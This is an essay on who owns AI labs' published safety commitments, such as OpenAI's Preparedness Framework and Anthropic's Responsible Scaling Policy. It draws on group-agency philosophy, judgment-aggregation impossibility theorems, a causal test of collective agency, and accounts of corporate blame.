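# Collective Ownership of Safety Commitments and the Autonomy of Researchers in AI Labs

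## What is a lab's safety commitment, and what would it mean to own it collectively?

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, publish promises about how they will keep those systems from causing disasters. OpenAI makes one on the first page of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025): "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards". The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Who does "we" refer to in this promise?

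The word "we" appears twice in the sentence and probably refers to different people each time. Engineers build safeguards. Far fewer people can decide to deploy a model. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A researcher who joined last month and never saw a draft is also part of "we" in a loose sense. The company itself may be too, which existed before that researcher joined and will probably exist after they leave.

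OpenAI has already had to apply the framework to a model at its highest danger level. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, the company judged that its model Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards. (Two weeks earlier, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had announced that it would revise the framework, so the wording may not last.)

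### What labs promise

A safety commitment is a lab's statement that it will do, or not do, something to limit the risks of its AI systems. It can be a single line in a blog post, but the most important commitments are mostly in frontier safety frameworks. A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards and decisions are required when its models have certain dangerous capabilities. "Frontier" models are those that match or exceed the most advanced existing models.

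A lab tests a model and compares the results with thresholds for dangerous abilities, which determine what it must have in place before the next step. In biology, for example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then needs strong security controls, and it must have safeguards against misuse before any outside release. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. In that case, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

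Safety frameworks contain promises of very different strength. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has examples of all the main kinds of promise.

Some promises are conditional limits, like OpenAI's sentence. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* similarly ties the development or deployment of a dangerous model to safeguards. Anthropic's version has more conditions. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could do roughly the work of its whole research staff, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so whether the limit applies depends on the company's own belief about its rivals. The previous version, Anthropic's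 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), had a plainer pledge not to train or deploy such models "unless" safeguards were in place. The company dropped that pledge in its 2026 revision.

Other promises concern procedure. Anthropic promises to keep a named officer in charge of the policy, to give staff a way to report breaches of it, and to commission an outside review about once a year. The review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not the results of following them. A lab could keep every promise of this kind and still release something dangerous.

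Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. Where a Risk Report describes protective measures, Anthropic will either keep its practice in line with the description or report noteworthy departures from it. It can therefore keep this promise by changing its practice and reporting the change, although it adds that it should try hard not to let lasting changes raise the risk significantly.

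The last category is aspirations, such as the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments" and says it will grade its own progress in public. It also makes recommendations for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a March 2026 analysis for the research organisation GovAI, think it sensible to separate unilateral commitments from industry recommendations, but would have liked more unilateral commitments. By the definition above, a goal is not a safety commitment, but a promise to report whether the lab met it is.

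Who owns a promise matters most for the conditional limits. One person with the right job can write a report or run a review, but holding back a finished model may require restraint from many people when a good number of them would rather release it.

### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Such frameworks became common after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, had agreed to voluntary commitments. Under these commitments, archived in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory undertakes to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation, explain how it will stay below those thresholds,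 and say what it will do if a model reaches them. "In the extreme", the signatories commit not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. The condition is the same as in OpenAI's sentence, but here it also covers development.

In the sixth paragraph, the signatories undertake to follow everything before it, including by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". So the organisation's promise is supposed to become particular people's work, with resources to do it. Yet the text is about organisations, and no individual is a party to it. The signatories' approaches "may evolve", as long as they publish the changes and their reasons.

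Twelve companies have frameworks, according to the latest counts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported "at least 12" in November 2025, more than double the figure at the start of that year. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave the same figure for December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Williams and Freund counted twelve, including Anthropic, in March 2026.

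By then four more companies had joined the original sixteen, which leaves eight signatories outside the twelve. All eight had agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of them, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had still not published one in late 2025. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework dealt with AI that runs on devices. So at least six companies missed a deadline they had publicly agreed to. It would be hard to name a person who broke a promise in any of those cases, and whether some person must have broken one depends on who owned the promise.

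### Three ways to own a promise

Philosophers have mostly approached collective ownership through blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* starts from a 1970 essay by Joel Feinberg, who distinguished a group that is at fault because each of its members is at fault from a group whose fault is its own and cannot be divided among them. An older dispute underlies this distinction. Individualists hold that facts about individuals can, at least in principle, explain everything a group does, while holists hold that some groups act in ways that do not reduce to what their members do and want.

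Promises, too, may belong to each member individually (distributive ownership), to the members together (joint ownership), or to the organisation itself (corporate ownership). These differ most clearly when people leave. Suppose that everyone who wrote, approved or endorsed OpenAI's April 2025 commitment has gone, from the board down to the newest researcher, and their successors have a model above the "High" threshold without adequate safeguards. Has anybody promised not to release it?

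On the distributive reading, "we won't deploy" is shorthand for many separate promises, each of the form "I won't help to deploy". The employees who made these promises have left. They may still feel bound, but they no longer have a model to withhold, and the current staff, who do have one, never promised anything. The sentence on the website would record what some earlier employees resolved. To keep the commitment in force, OpenAI would have to get the promise from every new recruit, and a recruit who declined would not be bound by it.

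Sharing a promise among thousands of employees does not necessarily leave each with little responsibility for it. The encyclopedia discusses Michael Zimmerman's example of several people pushing a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. Zimmerman argues that every willing participant is fully responsible, however many others are pushing, since otherwise people could reduce their own blame by getting friends to join in. Others, including Feinberg, would base each person's share on their contribution. Even on that view, the encyclopedia points out, there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide among the group.

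Joint ownership ties members to one another through what the philosopher Margaret Gilbert calls a joint commitment, which people make together and none of them can cancel alone. A researcher at OpenAI who changes their mind in June therefore remains bound by what the group undertook in April, which makes a joint commitment stronger than a set of private resolutions. It is less clear what happens when all the original members leave, and it seems to depend on how they leave. If they leave together, their successors are not party to the commitment, but if they leave one by one, and each newcomer takes it up with those still there, it could survive a complete change of staff. A person who joins to work on chips and never hears of the framework, however, is at best a doubtful party to it.

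Under the corporate reading, the promise is unchanged. OpenAI made it, still exists, and would break it by releasing the model. People already think this way about a company's debts, which don't vanish when the finance director resigns. The philosopher Peter French distinguishes aggregates, such as a crowd at an accident, from what he calls conglomerates, which have internal structures for making decisions and admitting members. These structures let a group keep its identity while its membership changes. The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen calls this "temporal independence", meaning that the organisation can reach further into the past and future than any of its members. One drawback is that a company might have a commitment that nobody working there has ever believed in.

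The labs' practice fits the corporate reading best. Organisations agreed to the Seoul text, and METR describes the frameworks as "corporate protocols". Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, all using the same "we". Its chief executive and responsible officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. This procedure would make little sense if the commitment were distributive, because a board vote cannot change what an individual researcher has personally promised.

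Practice doesn't settle the matter, though. French's conglomerates need working procedures, but according to the encyclopedia entry, some clubs and teams have a formal structure even though their intentions are only the sum of what their members want. Where a group falls depends partly on its size, its complexity and its members' joint commitment to shared goals. A lab with several thousand people and a board seems to be a clear case, but it may be unclear who decides under its safety framework. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of the labs by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked "clear decision authority".

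A group agent is an organisation that forms judgements and goals by a set procedure and acts on them as one agent. If nobody can tell whose decision counts as the lab's decision that its safeguards are sufficient, there may be no group agent behind its promise about them, even if the lab is plainly a group agent when it borrows money or buys chips. A lab could therefore own some of its commitments as a group and others hardly at all.

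### Autonomy and responsibility

Moral autonomy means acting on one's own judgement of the reasons for and against an act, and remaining answerable for it. People who worry about researchers' independence often mean something else.

One such thing is academic freedom, the freedom to choose one's research questions and publish the answers. A lab could let a researcher choose every project and still expect them to help release a model solely because the company says it is safe. An engineer who has no say over their assignments can still weigh each one and take responsibility for doing it.

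Autonomy means judging the reasons for one's actions for oneself, which is different from being free to quit. A researcher who could resign any afternoon but does whatever the release team asks without thinking about it is not using their judgement. A colleague whose visa depends on the job may be unable to leave in practice and may still refuse a task that seems wrong. Autonomy also doesn't mean doing as one likes, since someone who concludes that they ought to accept the outcome of a fair procedure has judged the reasons for themselves. It is much less obvious that they can do this in advance, for decisions whose content they don't yet know.

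Responsibility can be backward-looking or forward-looking. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, a delay it said posed minimal risk. Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame or credit for what was done. Here it concerns whether anyone is at fault for the delay and, if so, whether that is the company or the staff who ran late. Forward-looking responsibility means having a duty to see that something is done, in this case that the next round happens on time. The two can fall on different people. An evaluator hired the following week would take on the duty to keep the next round on time but would not be to blame for the earlier delay.

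A forward-looking duty that belongs to nobody in particular is likely to go unmet. The philosopher Virginia Held imagines three pedestrians who find a man trapped in a collapsed building, with a bleeding leg that needs a tourniquet. They fail to agree on who should do what, and no one helps him. Held holds the three responsible, as a group, for failing to organise themselves. The encyclopedia entry questions this and would place the whole responsibility on the three as individuals. On either view, the case shows why the Seoul signatories were right to promise to assign roles as well as to deliver results.

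Legal liability, meaning exposure to penalties or claims under the law, is different again. It can fall on people who did nothing wrong, as when English or American law makes parents liable for what their young children do. A lab can also deserve blame without being liable, because it may promise more than any statute requires. The labs separate legal duties from voluntary commitments in their documents. OpenAI (2026) has a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law, and keeps the practices that go further in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and covers statutory duties in other documents.

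The difficulty with OpenAI's sentence is moral, and would remain even if no court ever considered it. OpenAI holds a model back only if people at OpenAI hold it back. A researcher there might study the evidence and honestly conclude that the safeguards are pointless and that waiting for them will do more harm than good. If the promise binds this researcher anyway, their own view of the reasons seems to count for nothing on the question where it matters most, and it is hard to see how they are autonomous. If it binds them only if they agree with it, the same is true of everyone else in the company. The commitment OpenAI presented as its own then looks like a set of personal resolutions that coincide for now, and the organisation seems to own no commitment.

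## Can an organisation hold a judgement that its members do not?

OpenAI's promise to wait for safeguards depends on a judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough. If the company owns the promise, it presumably has to be able to make that judgement itself. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that no group can. In a passage from the 1970s, he called talk of a group's beliefs and promises "plainly metaphorical". *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, by the philosopher Philip Pettit (2003), quotes the passage and rejects it. On Quinton's summative view, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. For example, the working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions if most workers are.

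The summative view fits labs badly. Most of OpenAI's staff have probably never studied the safeguards on a given model and have no opinion about them, yet the company publishes a conclusion. Pettit also objects that the view gives no reason to single out the whole group. If most of the left-handed employees agreed about something, they would hold a belief as a group in the same sense that the company does.

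Peter French's work from the late 1970s on companies contains a reply to Quinton. A company has what French calls an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of positions and powers and a set of rules for recognising which decisions are the company's. Suppose three directors vote to delay a model. One fears a lawsuit, another wants more time for marketing, and the third dislikes the head of product. If they vote at a proper meeting, and the delay fits the company's safety policy, then on French's account the company has delayed the model for the sake of safety, even though no director voted for that reason.

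A sceptic can answer that the structure only redescribes the directors' votes. All three wanted a delay, and the policy gave them a respectable reason for it. French's case would be stronger if a company could reach a conclusion that everyone involved in the decision rejected, which can happen with just three voters and ordinary majority rule.

### A launch review

A hypothetical lab launches a model if and only if the model's dangerous capabilities are below a threshold, its safeguards against misuse work, and the lab's security is adequate. (Real frameworks are usually more lenient and allow a model above the threshold if it has stronger safeguards.) Three reviewers, A, B and C, each find a different fault.

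| | Capabilities below threshold? | Safeguards work? | Security adequate? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer applies the rule correctly, since one failed condition is enough to oppose a launch. If the lab votes only on whether to launch, the proposal loses three to none. If it votes on each condition and applies its rule to the results, every condition passes two to one and the model launches. If it votes on all four questions and keeps every result, it holds that the model meets every condition for launch but should not launch, an inconsistent position that none of the reviewers holds.

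Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' votes on every question or keep its judgements consistent, but it can't be sure of doing both. The launch review has the same pattern of votes as one of Pettit's examples, in which the workers who own a company decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. In 1986, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to the problem as it arises in courts where several judges rule on connected questions. Earlier versions go back to 1922, according to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014).

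Voting on each condition and voting directly on the launch lead to different mistakes. Suppose that each reviewer judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If a model meets all three conditions, voting on the conditions clears it about 72% of the time, and voting on the launch only about 52%. If the model fails exactly one condition, voting on the conditions clears it about 8% of the time, and voting on the launch about 4.5%. A lab that fears a bad launch much more than a needless delay therefore has some reason to vote on the launch. It would then sometimes hold back a model without being able to name a condition that most reviewers thought the model had failed.

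### The impossibility theorems

Majority voting is only one of many rules with this problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, consider a group that has to judge at least two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim. They look for a rule that turns the members' judgements into group judgements and meets six conditions:

- Completeness: for every proposition on the agenda, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation.
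- Consistency: the group never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- Deductive closure: if the judgements that the group accepts entail another proposition on the agenda, the group accepts that one too.
- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: if members swap their sets of views with one another, the group's judgements stay the same.
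- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule meets all six. The launch review can illustrate the proof if the security question is already settled, leaving only two conditions. Suppose reviewer A accepts that both conditions hold, B accepts only the one about capabilities, and C accepts only the one about safeguards. Two reviewers then accept "capabilities are below the threshold", two accept "safeguards work", and two accept "the conditions do not both hold". Given anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that both conditions hold. Deductive closure then requires it to accept that capabilities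 are below the threshold, which is one of the statements it did not accept.

For a larger odd number of reviewers, List and Pettit add pairs in which one reviewer accepts both conditions and the other rejects both, which keeps the three totals equal. For an even number, they construct a tie between "both hold" and "not both", so the group has to accept both statements or neither.

A person's consistency depends on how their answers fit together, but a rule that decides each question separately does not track which answers came from the same person. The count shows two votes for safeguards and two for security, but not that only one reviewer voted for both. One way to guarantee a consistent result is to adopt one person's answers to every question.

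Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, drop anonymity, so members need not have equal influence. They keep universal domain and systematicity, and require "collective rationality", meaning that the group's judgements are complete and could all be true together, which implies deductive closure. They show that every rule meeting these conditions is either a dictatorship, which copies one person's judgements on every question, or an inverse dictatorship, which reverses them all.

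This first theorem applies to agendas that are "minimally connected". Such an agenda must contain at least three propositions that cannot all be true, but could be if any one were dropped. It must also contain a conflicting set that becomes consistent if any one member is dropped, and also if some even number of its members are reversed. The launch review meets both requirements. Its three conditions together conflict with "do not launch", any three of these four propositions are compatible, and reversing the first two conditions removes the conflict. An inverse dictatorship would fail here, because reversing A's answers would mean launching a model with bad safeguards and bad security. A systematic rule that is always rational must therefore make one reviewer a dictator.

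In their second theorem, Dietrich and List replace systematicity with independence. The group's judgement on a proposition must still depend only on who accepts that proposition, but the lab may use different rules for different questions, such as a simple majority for security and unanimity for safeguards. They add a unanimity principle, by which the group accepts whatever every member accepts. Again only dictatorships meet the conditions, provided the agenda is "path-connected" as well as minimally connected. In a path-connected agenda, a chain of inferences leads from any proposition that could be true or false to any other. Each inference may use further propositions from the agenda, if these are compatible with its starting point and, separately, with the denial of its conclusion.

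The launch review is not path-connected, because no chain of inferences leads from a "no" to a "yes". From "safeguards do not work" one can infer "do not launch", and from "do not launch", given that two conditions hold, one can infer that the third fails. A rule without a dictator is therefore possible. According to *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010), the only consistent question-by-question rules for an agenda of this shape, under a mild constraint, are oligarchies, in which the group answers yes to a question exactly when everyone in some fixed set of people does.

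If that set contains all three reviewers, each has a veto on every condition. The lab then concludes that the capabilities are too dangerous, the safeguards do not work, the security is inadequate and it should not launch. These conclusions are consistent, although a majority disagrees with each of the first three. One might expect a cautious organisation to behave this way, but the rule lets one mistaken reviewer block any model.

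Vetoes can fail when the lab has to rank several options. Suppose it can release a model to everyone, release it to selected customers, or delay, and it prefers the more cautious of any two options unless all the reviewers prefer the other. One reviewer ranks full release first, then delay, then selective release. Everyone else ranks selective release first, then full release, then delay. The lab prefers delay to selective release and selective release to full release, because the reviewers disagree about both pairs. But it also prefers full release to delay, because all the reviewers do, so its preferences are circular.

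Dietrich and List show that when there are at least three options to rank, the agenda is path-connected and only a dictatorship meets their conditions. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about voting follows as a special case.

### Ways out and their costs

Organisations do reach consistent decisions, so they must relax at least one of List and Pettit's six conditions. List and Pettit examine what a group gains and loses by relaxing each one.

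A lab might relax universal domain in the hope that its reviewers will come to agree. They don't have to agree completely. Majority voting is consistent for an odd number of people if they can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it all stand to one side of those who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. Reviewers who differed only in how cautious they were might line up like this. A, B and C cannot, because each disagrees with the other two on one condition, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. A lab that picks reviewers for their different expertise should expect fairly often to find that they cannot be lined up.

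Relaxing anonymity means giving someone authority. A chief executive or responsible officer could decide everything, or step in only when the votes conflict. List and Pettit think that many corporate bodies implicitly rely on their directors in this way, subject to appeal or a shareholder revolt. OpenAI's arrangement, in which senior staff recommend and the leadership decides, looks similar. The drawback is that the group's judgement may then be only that of the person in charge.

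The lab can also give up systematicity by treating some questions as prior to others. It votes on the three conditions and derives the launch decision from the results. But people may disagree about which questions come first, and the choice can change the decision. If the lab combines safeguards and security into one question, "is the model protected?", only A answers yes. That condition fails by two votes to one, and the lab does not launch, even though the votes on the original conditions are unchanged. Whoever writes the review form may therefore have more influence than any reviewer.

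Giving up completeness does less harm in some cases than in others. With four questions, a group avoids contradictions if it accepts only what more than three quarters of its members accept. In a group of three, that means all three members. The lab would then decide not to launch and take no position on any of the conditions. That works well enough when doing nothing is safe, but a group that needs near-unanimity to form a view will often be unable to act, even when it needs to fix something urgently.

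List and Pettit reject the two remaining options, tolerating contradictions and ignoring what one's judgements imply. A lab that did either could publish a report that the model met every condition and, on the same day, decline to launch it. Nobody could then use the lab's judgements to decide what to do next.

Pettit later recommended a mixed procedure in *Five elements of group agency* (2023). The group votes on each question in turn and checks the result against its earlier votes. If they conflict, members find the smallest set of votes that causes the conflict and discuss which to give up. A, B and C would vote on the three conditions without conflict, vote against launching, and then have to reopen one of the four results. They might change their minds about security or decide to launch after all. If they cannot agree, Pettit says, they have failed as a group and may have to dissolve.

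### Pettit's case for group minds

A lab cannot avoid the dilemma by never voting on reasons, because the same conflict can develop over several months. Suppose a lab's board has three members, X, Y and Z. In March, X and Y outvote Z and adopt a policy against releasing any model above a certain threshold without a particular safeguard. In June, X and Z outvote Y and find that a new model is above the threshold. By September the safeguard still doesn't exist, and the board votes on release. X votes against. Y still thinks the model is below the threshold and Z never accepted the policy, so both vote in favour and the lab releases the model. Given what the board found in June, the release breaks the lab's policy, although each member has been consistent.

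The lab can keep its March promise only if it lets its earlier judgements settle the September question, against the wishes of most of its board. Pettit argues that every group with a purpose will face cases like this, because its past judgements accumulate and bear on new decisions. The group can sometimes revise an old judgement, but if it did so every time, neither its members nor outsiders could take it seriously. A group that keeps its record coherent has "collectivised" reason, in Pettit's phrase. Its views last over time, guide what it does, and can differ from its members' views, even from a view they all share.

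Pettit concludes that such a group is a subject with beliefs and intentions, because it does what we expect of anything that has them. Human minds are made of biological material that isn't obviously mental, so what a group is made of shouldn't rule it out either. Pettit calls these groups autonomous, meaning only that a group's view on a question need not match its members' views. This is a different sense of the word from a researcher's moral autonomy.

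The impossibility theorems do not by themselves show that an organisation can hold a judgement that its members do not. They apply to anything that combines several sets of answers. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026), for instance, applies the dictatorship theorem to different perspectives on the truth of vague sentences, but this is no reason to think that a language has a mind. An average of examiners' marks can also be a mark that no examiner gave. If A, B and C met once, filled in a form and never spoke again, "launch" would be the output of a procedure, and would be hard to call anybody's judgement.

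Pettit's argument therefore depends on what the group does with the output. *Five elements of group agency* describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but there is no fact about what this group would have done for a child on a crumbling cliff, because it has no procedure for making new plans. A company has such a procedure. On this account, a lab judges its safeguards insufficient if it holds back the model because of that finding, takes the finding into account in later decisions, and revises it when good evidence comes in against it. If executives ignore a review whenever it is inconvenient, the review is not the lab's judgement, even if the lab describes it that way in its documents.

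The members do not have to share the judgement. Pettit thinks it is enough that they knowingly, even if unwillingly, go along with it and accept that others will do the same. A, B and C can all remain convinced that the launch is a mistake while the lab treats the model as ready.

Such a group can also commit itself. A person who reports an intention but doesn't act on it can say that they misread their own mind or that they changed it. Pettit argues that a group can never use the first excuse for an intention its authorised voice has declared, because the declaration creates the intention. If the group also rules out the second excuse, it has made a pledge. Most safety frameworks are weaker than pledges by this standard, because labs reserve the right to revise them. A lab can still say that it has changed a threshold since publishing it, though not that it misunderstood the threshold at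 the time.

### Reduction and supervenience

None of this requires anything beyond people and what they do. If A, B and C keep their views and the lab keeps its procedure, the result cannot change. Philosophers say that the group's judgement supervenes on the members' contributions, meaning that the judgement cannot differ unless the contributions do.

List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, accept this but deny that the dependence works one proposition at a time. Suppose that all three reviewers in the launch review had opposed the launch because they thought security was inadequate. The vote on launching would still have been three to none against, but a lab that votes on the conditions would now refuse to launch, whereas with the original votes it would go ahead. Someone who knows only what the reviewers think about launching therefore cannot tell what the lab will conclude.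 They need to know each reviewer's whole set of judgements and the procedure.

This is a good reply to Quinton, whose view ties each belief of the group to the same belief in its members. It has less force against the philosopher Kirk Ludwig's reductive account, which does not need that tie. Ludwig starts from ordinary sentences about doing things together, such as "We lifted the bench." On his analysis, this means that there was one event, the lifting of the bench, to which each of us and nobody else contributed, so the only agents are the individual people, even though the sentence seems to mention a group that lifts.

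Ludwig extends this to organisations through the roles people accept. A spokesperson's announcement counts as the company's because the people concerned have given the spokesperson the job of speaking for them. "The lab judged the model ready" would then mean roughly that certain people voted in certain roles, and that others accept the result as settling what to do in the lab's name. This can be true even if nobody believes the model is ready, and it doesn't require the lab to be a separate entity with beliefs of its own. Ludwig's account is therefore consistent with every line of the table above.

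The discursive dilemma shows that a group's view need not be the common view of its members, but every fact about the group could still be a complicated fact about people and their rules. List and Pettit think this is compatible with group agency, since a system can be an agent because of how its parts work together. Ludwig thinks that once we have described the people and the rules, there is no further agent to describe. The disagreement is partly about what "agent" means. It also matters whether we learn anything by treating the lab as an agent that we would not learn from a list of its staff and procedures.

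### A causal test

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this last question into a formal test. A group counts as a collective agent if treating it as one goal-directed agent correctly predicts what it does, including what it would do if somebody changed its members. The paper leaves aside whether the group has anything like a shared intention.

Jørgensen and colleagues begin with a detailed causal model of the individuals. Each variable, such as an action or its result, has a mechanism that determines how the variable responds to the others. For a decision, the mechanism is the decision-maker's policy. In the main version of the test, a mechanism is an agent with a given goal if its policy serves that goal as well as possible, whatever the other mechanisms are. Even a rock meets this definition if its goal ranks all outcomes equally. They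 therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in response to some change in the other mechanisms.

Next comes a simpler model, in which one variable can stand for many. It has to satisfy the equation

P[τ(V); y] = P*[V*; ω(y)]

V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the simple ones, and y is a change to the mechanisms in the detailed model. τ translates values into the simple model's terms, and ω translates changes. On the left, one makes the change among the individuals and then translates the result. On the right, one translates the change first and then makes it in the simple model. If the two sides agree for every change that ω can translate, the simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. The group is a collective agent if it appears in the simple model as an agent.

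One of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples is the actor-critic, a common design for learning systems. The actor chooses actions that the critic predicts will earn a high reward, and the critic optimises only the accuracy of its predictions. Neither has the reward itself as its goal. Yet they prove that, in a one-step version, a valid abstraction exists in which the whole system is a single agent that maximises the true reward. This is a clearer example than the launch review of a whole having a goal that none of its parts has.

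They also prove a result in the other direction. A group cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold: the mechanisms inside it never respond to changes in any other mechanism, the simple model loses no information about what the group is reacting to, and every change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. Loosely speaking, a lab whose staff all kept to fixed routines whatever happened around them would not be an agent.

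Collective agency can also be a matter of degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries in which a total of 1,000 citizens vote on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and trained a neural network to translate each change into a change in the countries' preferences. They then tested how well a model whose only agents were the five countries predicted pollution levels, compared with a forecast that ignored the changes.

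When the median vote decided, treating countries as agents cut the prediction error by 88.6%. With a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the harm their votes do to others, the error fell by 95%. But when each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the predictions were 9.3% worse than the forecast that ignored the changes. By this method, then, the same citizens formed something close to an agent under the first two procedures but not under the third.

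This partly answers the complaint that the discursive dilemma shows only that procedures matter, since some procedures make a group predictable as a single agent and others do not. But the simulation is a simple proof of concept that models preferences over one quantity, not judgements on connected questions. Its test also differs from Pettit's, because under median voting a country can behave like an agent while choosing roughly what its middle voter wants, so it need not hold any view that its citizens reject.

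One could in principle apply the same test to a lab by replacing the head of safety, or persuading half the reviewers that the thresholds are too strict, and seeing whether release decisions still follow the published framework. If they do, treating the lab as judging that its safeguards are insufficient lets us predict something that we could not predict from the staff's own opinions. If decisions instead depend on which executive won the latest argument, the lab resembles the countries with random dictators, and it is more accurate to attribute the judgement to the executives. Passing the test would not settle whether the lab could be blamed for what it did.

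## Can an organisation be to blame when no member is?

Suppose the lab in the launch review votes on each condition and releases the model, and somebody then uses it to do serious harm. A, B and C all opposed the launch, as the form shows. The lab released a dangerous model, but it is hard to say which person there did anything wrong.

This looks like a responsibility gap, or "void", in which individuals seem to bear less blame than the harm warrants, even if they bear some. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, mentions the Exxon Valdez oil spill as a possible example, because some people were at fault for the crash but their combined fault seems too small for the damage.

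List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that companies can be to blame, but warns that nobody can establish this by assigning them whatever blame is left over from their members. Perhaps some harms involve less blame than we would like. In List's example, a freak combination of pedestrian traffic causes a stampede in a town centre. People get hurt, but no pedestrian, police officer or local official did anything wrong, and the crowd is too loose a group to be an agent. Nobody is to blame, just as nobody is to blame for an earthquake. So a lab can bear the blame left over from A, B and C only if it is the sort of thing that can deserve blame.

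### Pettit's conditions

Pettit's 2007 essay *Responsibility Incorporated* gives the best-known account of what this takes. An agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice under three conditions. The choice must be value-relevant, meaning that some options are better or worse, or right or wrong. The agent must be able to judge the options in those terms, which takes both understanding and evidence. It must also have control, meaning that it can choose what its judgement requires because its judgement requires it. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit compares these conditions with the traditional catechism's conditions for a grave sin: serious matter, full knowledge and full consent.

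Labs face value-relevant choices, such as whether to release a model that could help someone make a pathogen. They can also judge those choices, because a group that can vote on whether its safeguards work can vote on whether releasing the model without them would be wrong.

A company might plead that it cannot make moral judgements. Pettit replies that this plea refutes itself, because the company would need the concepts of right and wrong to make it. That reply seems incomplete, because a sceptic thinks that only the person who drafts the plea is speaking, and so only that person needs the concepts. The reply works only if a company can speak for itself, which depends on Pettit's separate claim that an authorised declaration creates the company's intention.

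A company might also plead that it knows what is right but can't police its staff. Pettit might accept this once or twice. After that, a company with the resources to set up proper checks has no excuse, because it could have given itself the control it says it lacks. By this standard, a lab whose evaluation team is too small to meet a testing deadline has an excuse the first time, but little excuse if it misses the same deadline three years in a row.

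Control is the hardest condition for a company to meet, because everything a company does is also something that people do. Pettit's 2007 essay compares this to water boiling in a closed flask until the flask breaks. One molecule hits the glass at the weak spot, but the boiling made it nearly certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company "programs for" a result when its procedures make it likely that somebody will bring the result about. An engineer who presses a button controls their own act, while the company controls whether there will be someone to press it, and both can be to blame. The analogy shows that causes at two levels can coexist, but an individualist will object that somebody lit the burner, just as somebody set up the company's procedures.

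*Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* (Piovarchy 2023) applies the conditions to Volkswagen, which broke emissions laws with diesel cars that polluted far more on the road than in official tests. Extra pollution harms people, so the choice to cheat was value-relevant. The company understood the harm and the law, and it could have complied, since nobody forced it to cheat. Volkswagen therefore seems blameworthy.

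One could say the same about the managers and engineers who arranged the cheating. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees use Volkswagen for nearly the opposite purpose, listing it among the corporate harms where a responsibility void "would let culpable managers off the hook". The case illustrates how a company might meet Pettit's conditions, but it is a poor example of a company that is to blame when nobody in it is. A closer example is Pettit's own, the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry whose operator turned out to be sloppy at every level.

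Pettit also argues for blaming some groups that do not yet meet the conditions. Parents often hold teenagers responsible slightly before they are ready, because this helps them become responsible. Similarly, if outsiders blame a loosely organised group for what people do in its name, its members have a reason to set up procedures for controlling it. If nobody can tell who decides whether a lab's safeguards are sufficient, public criticism might lead the lab to appoint someone to decide.

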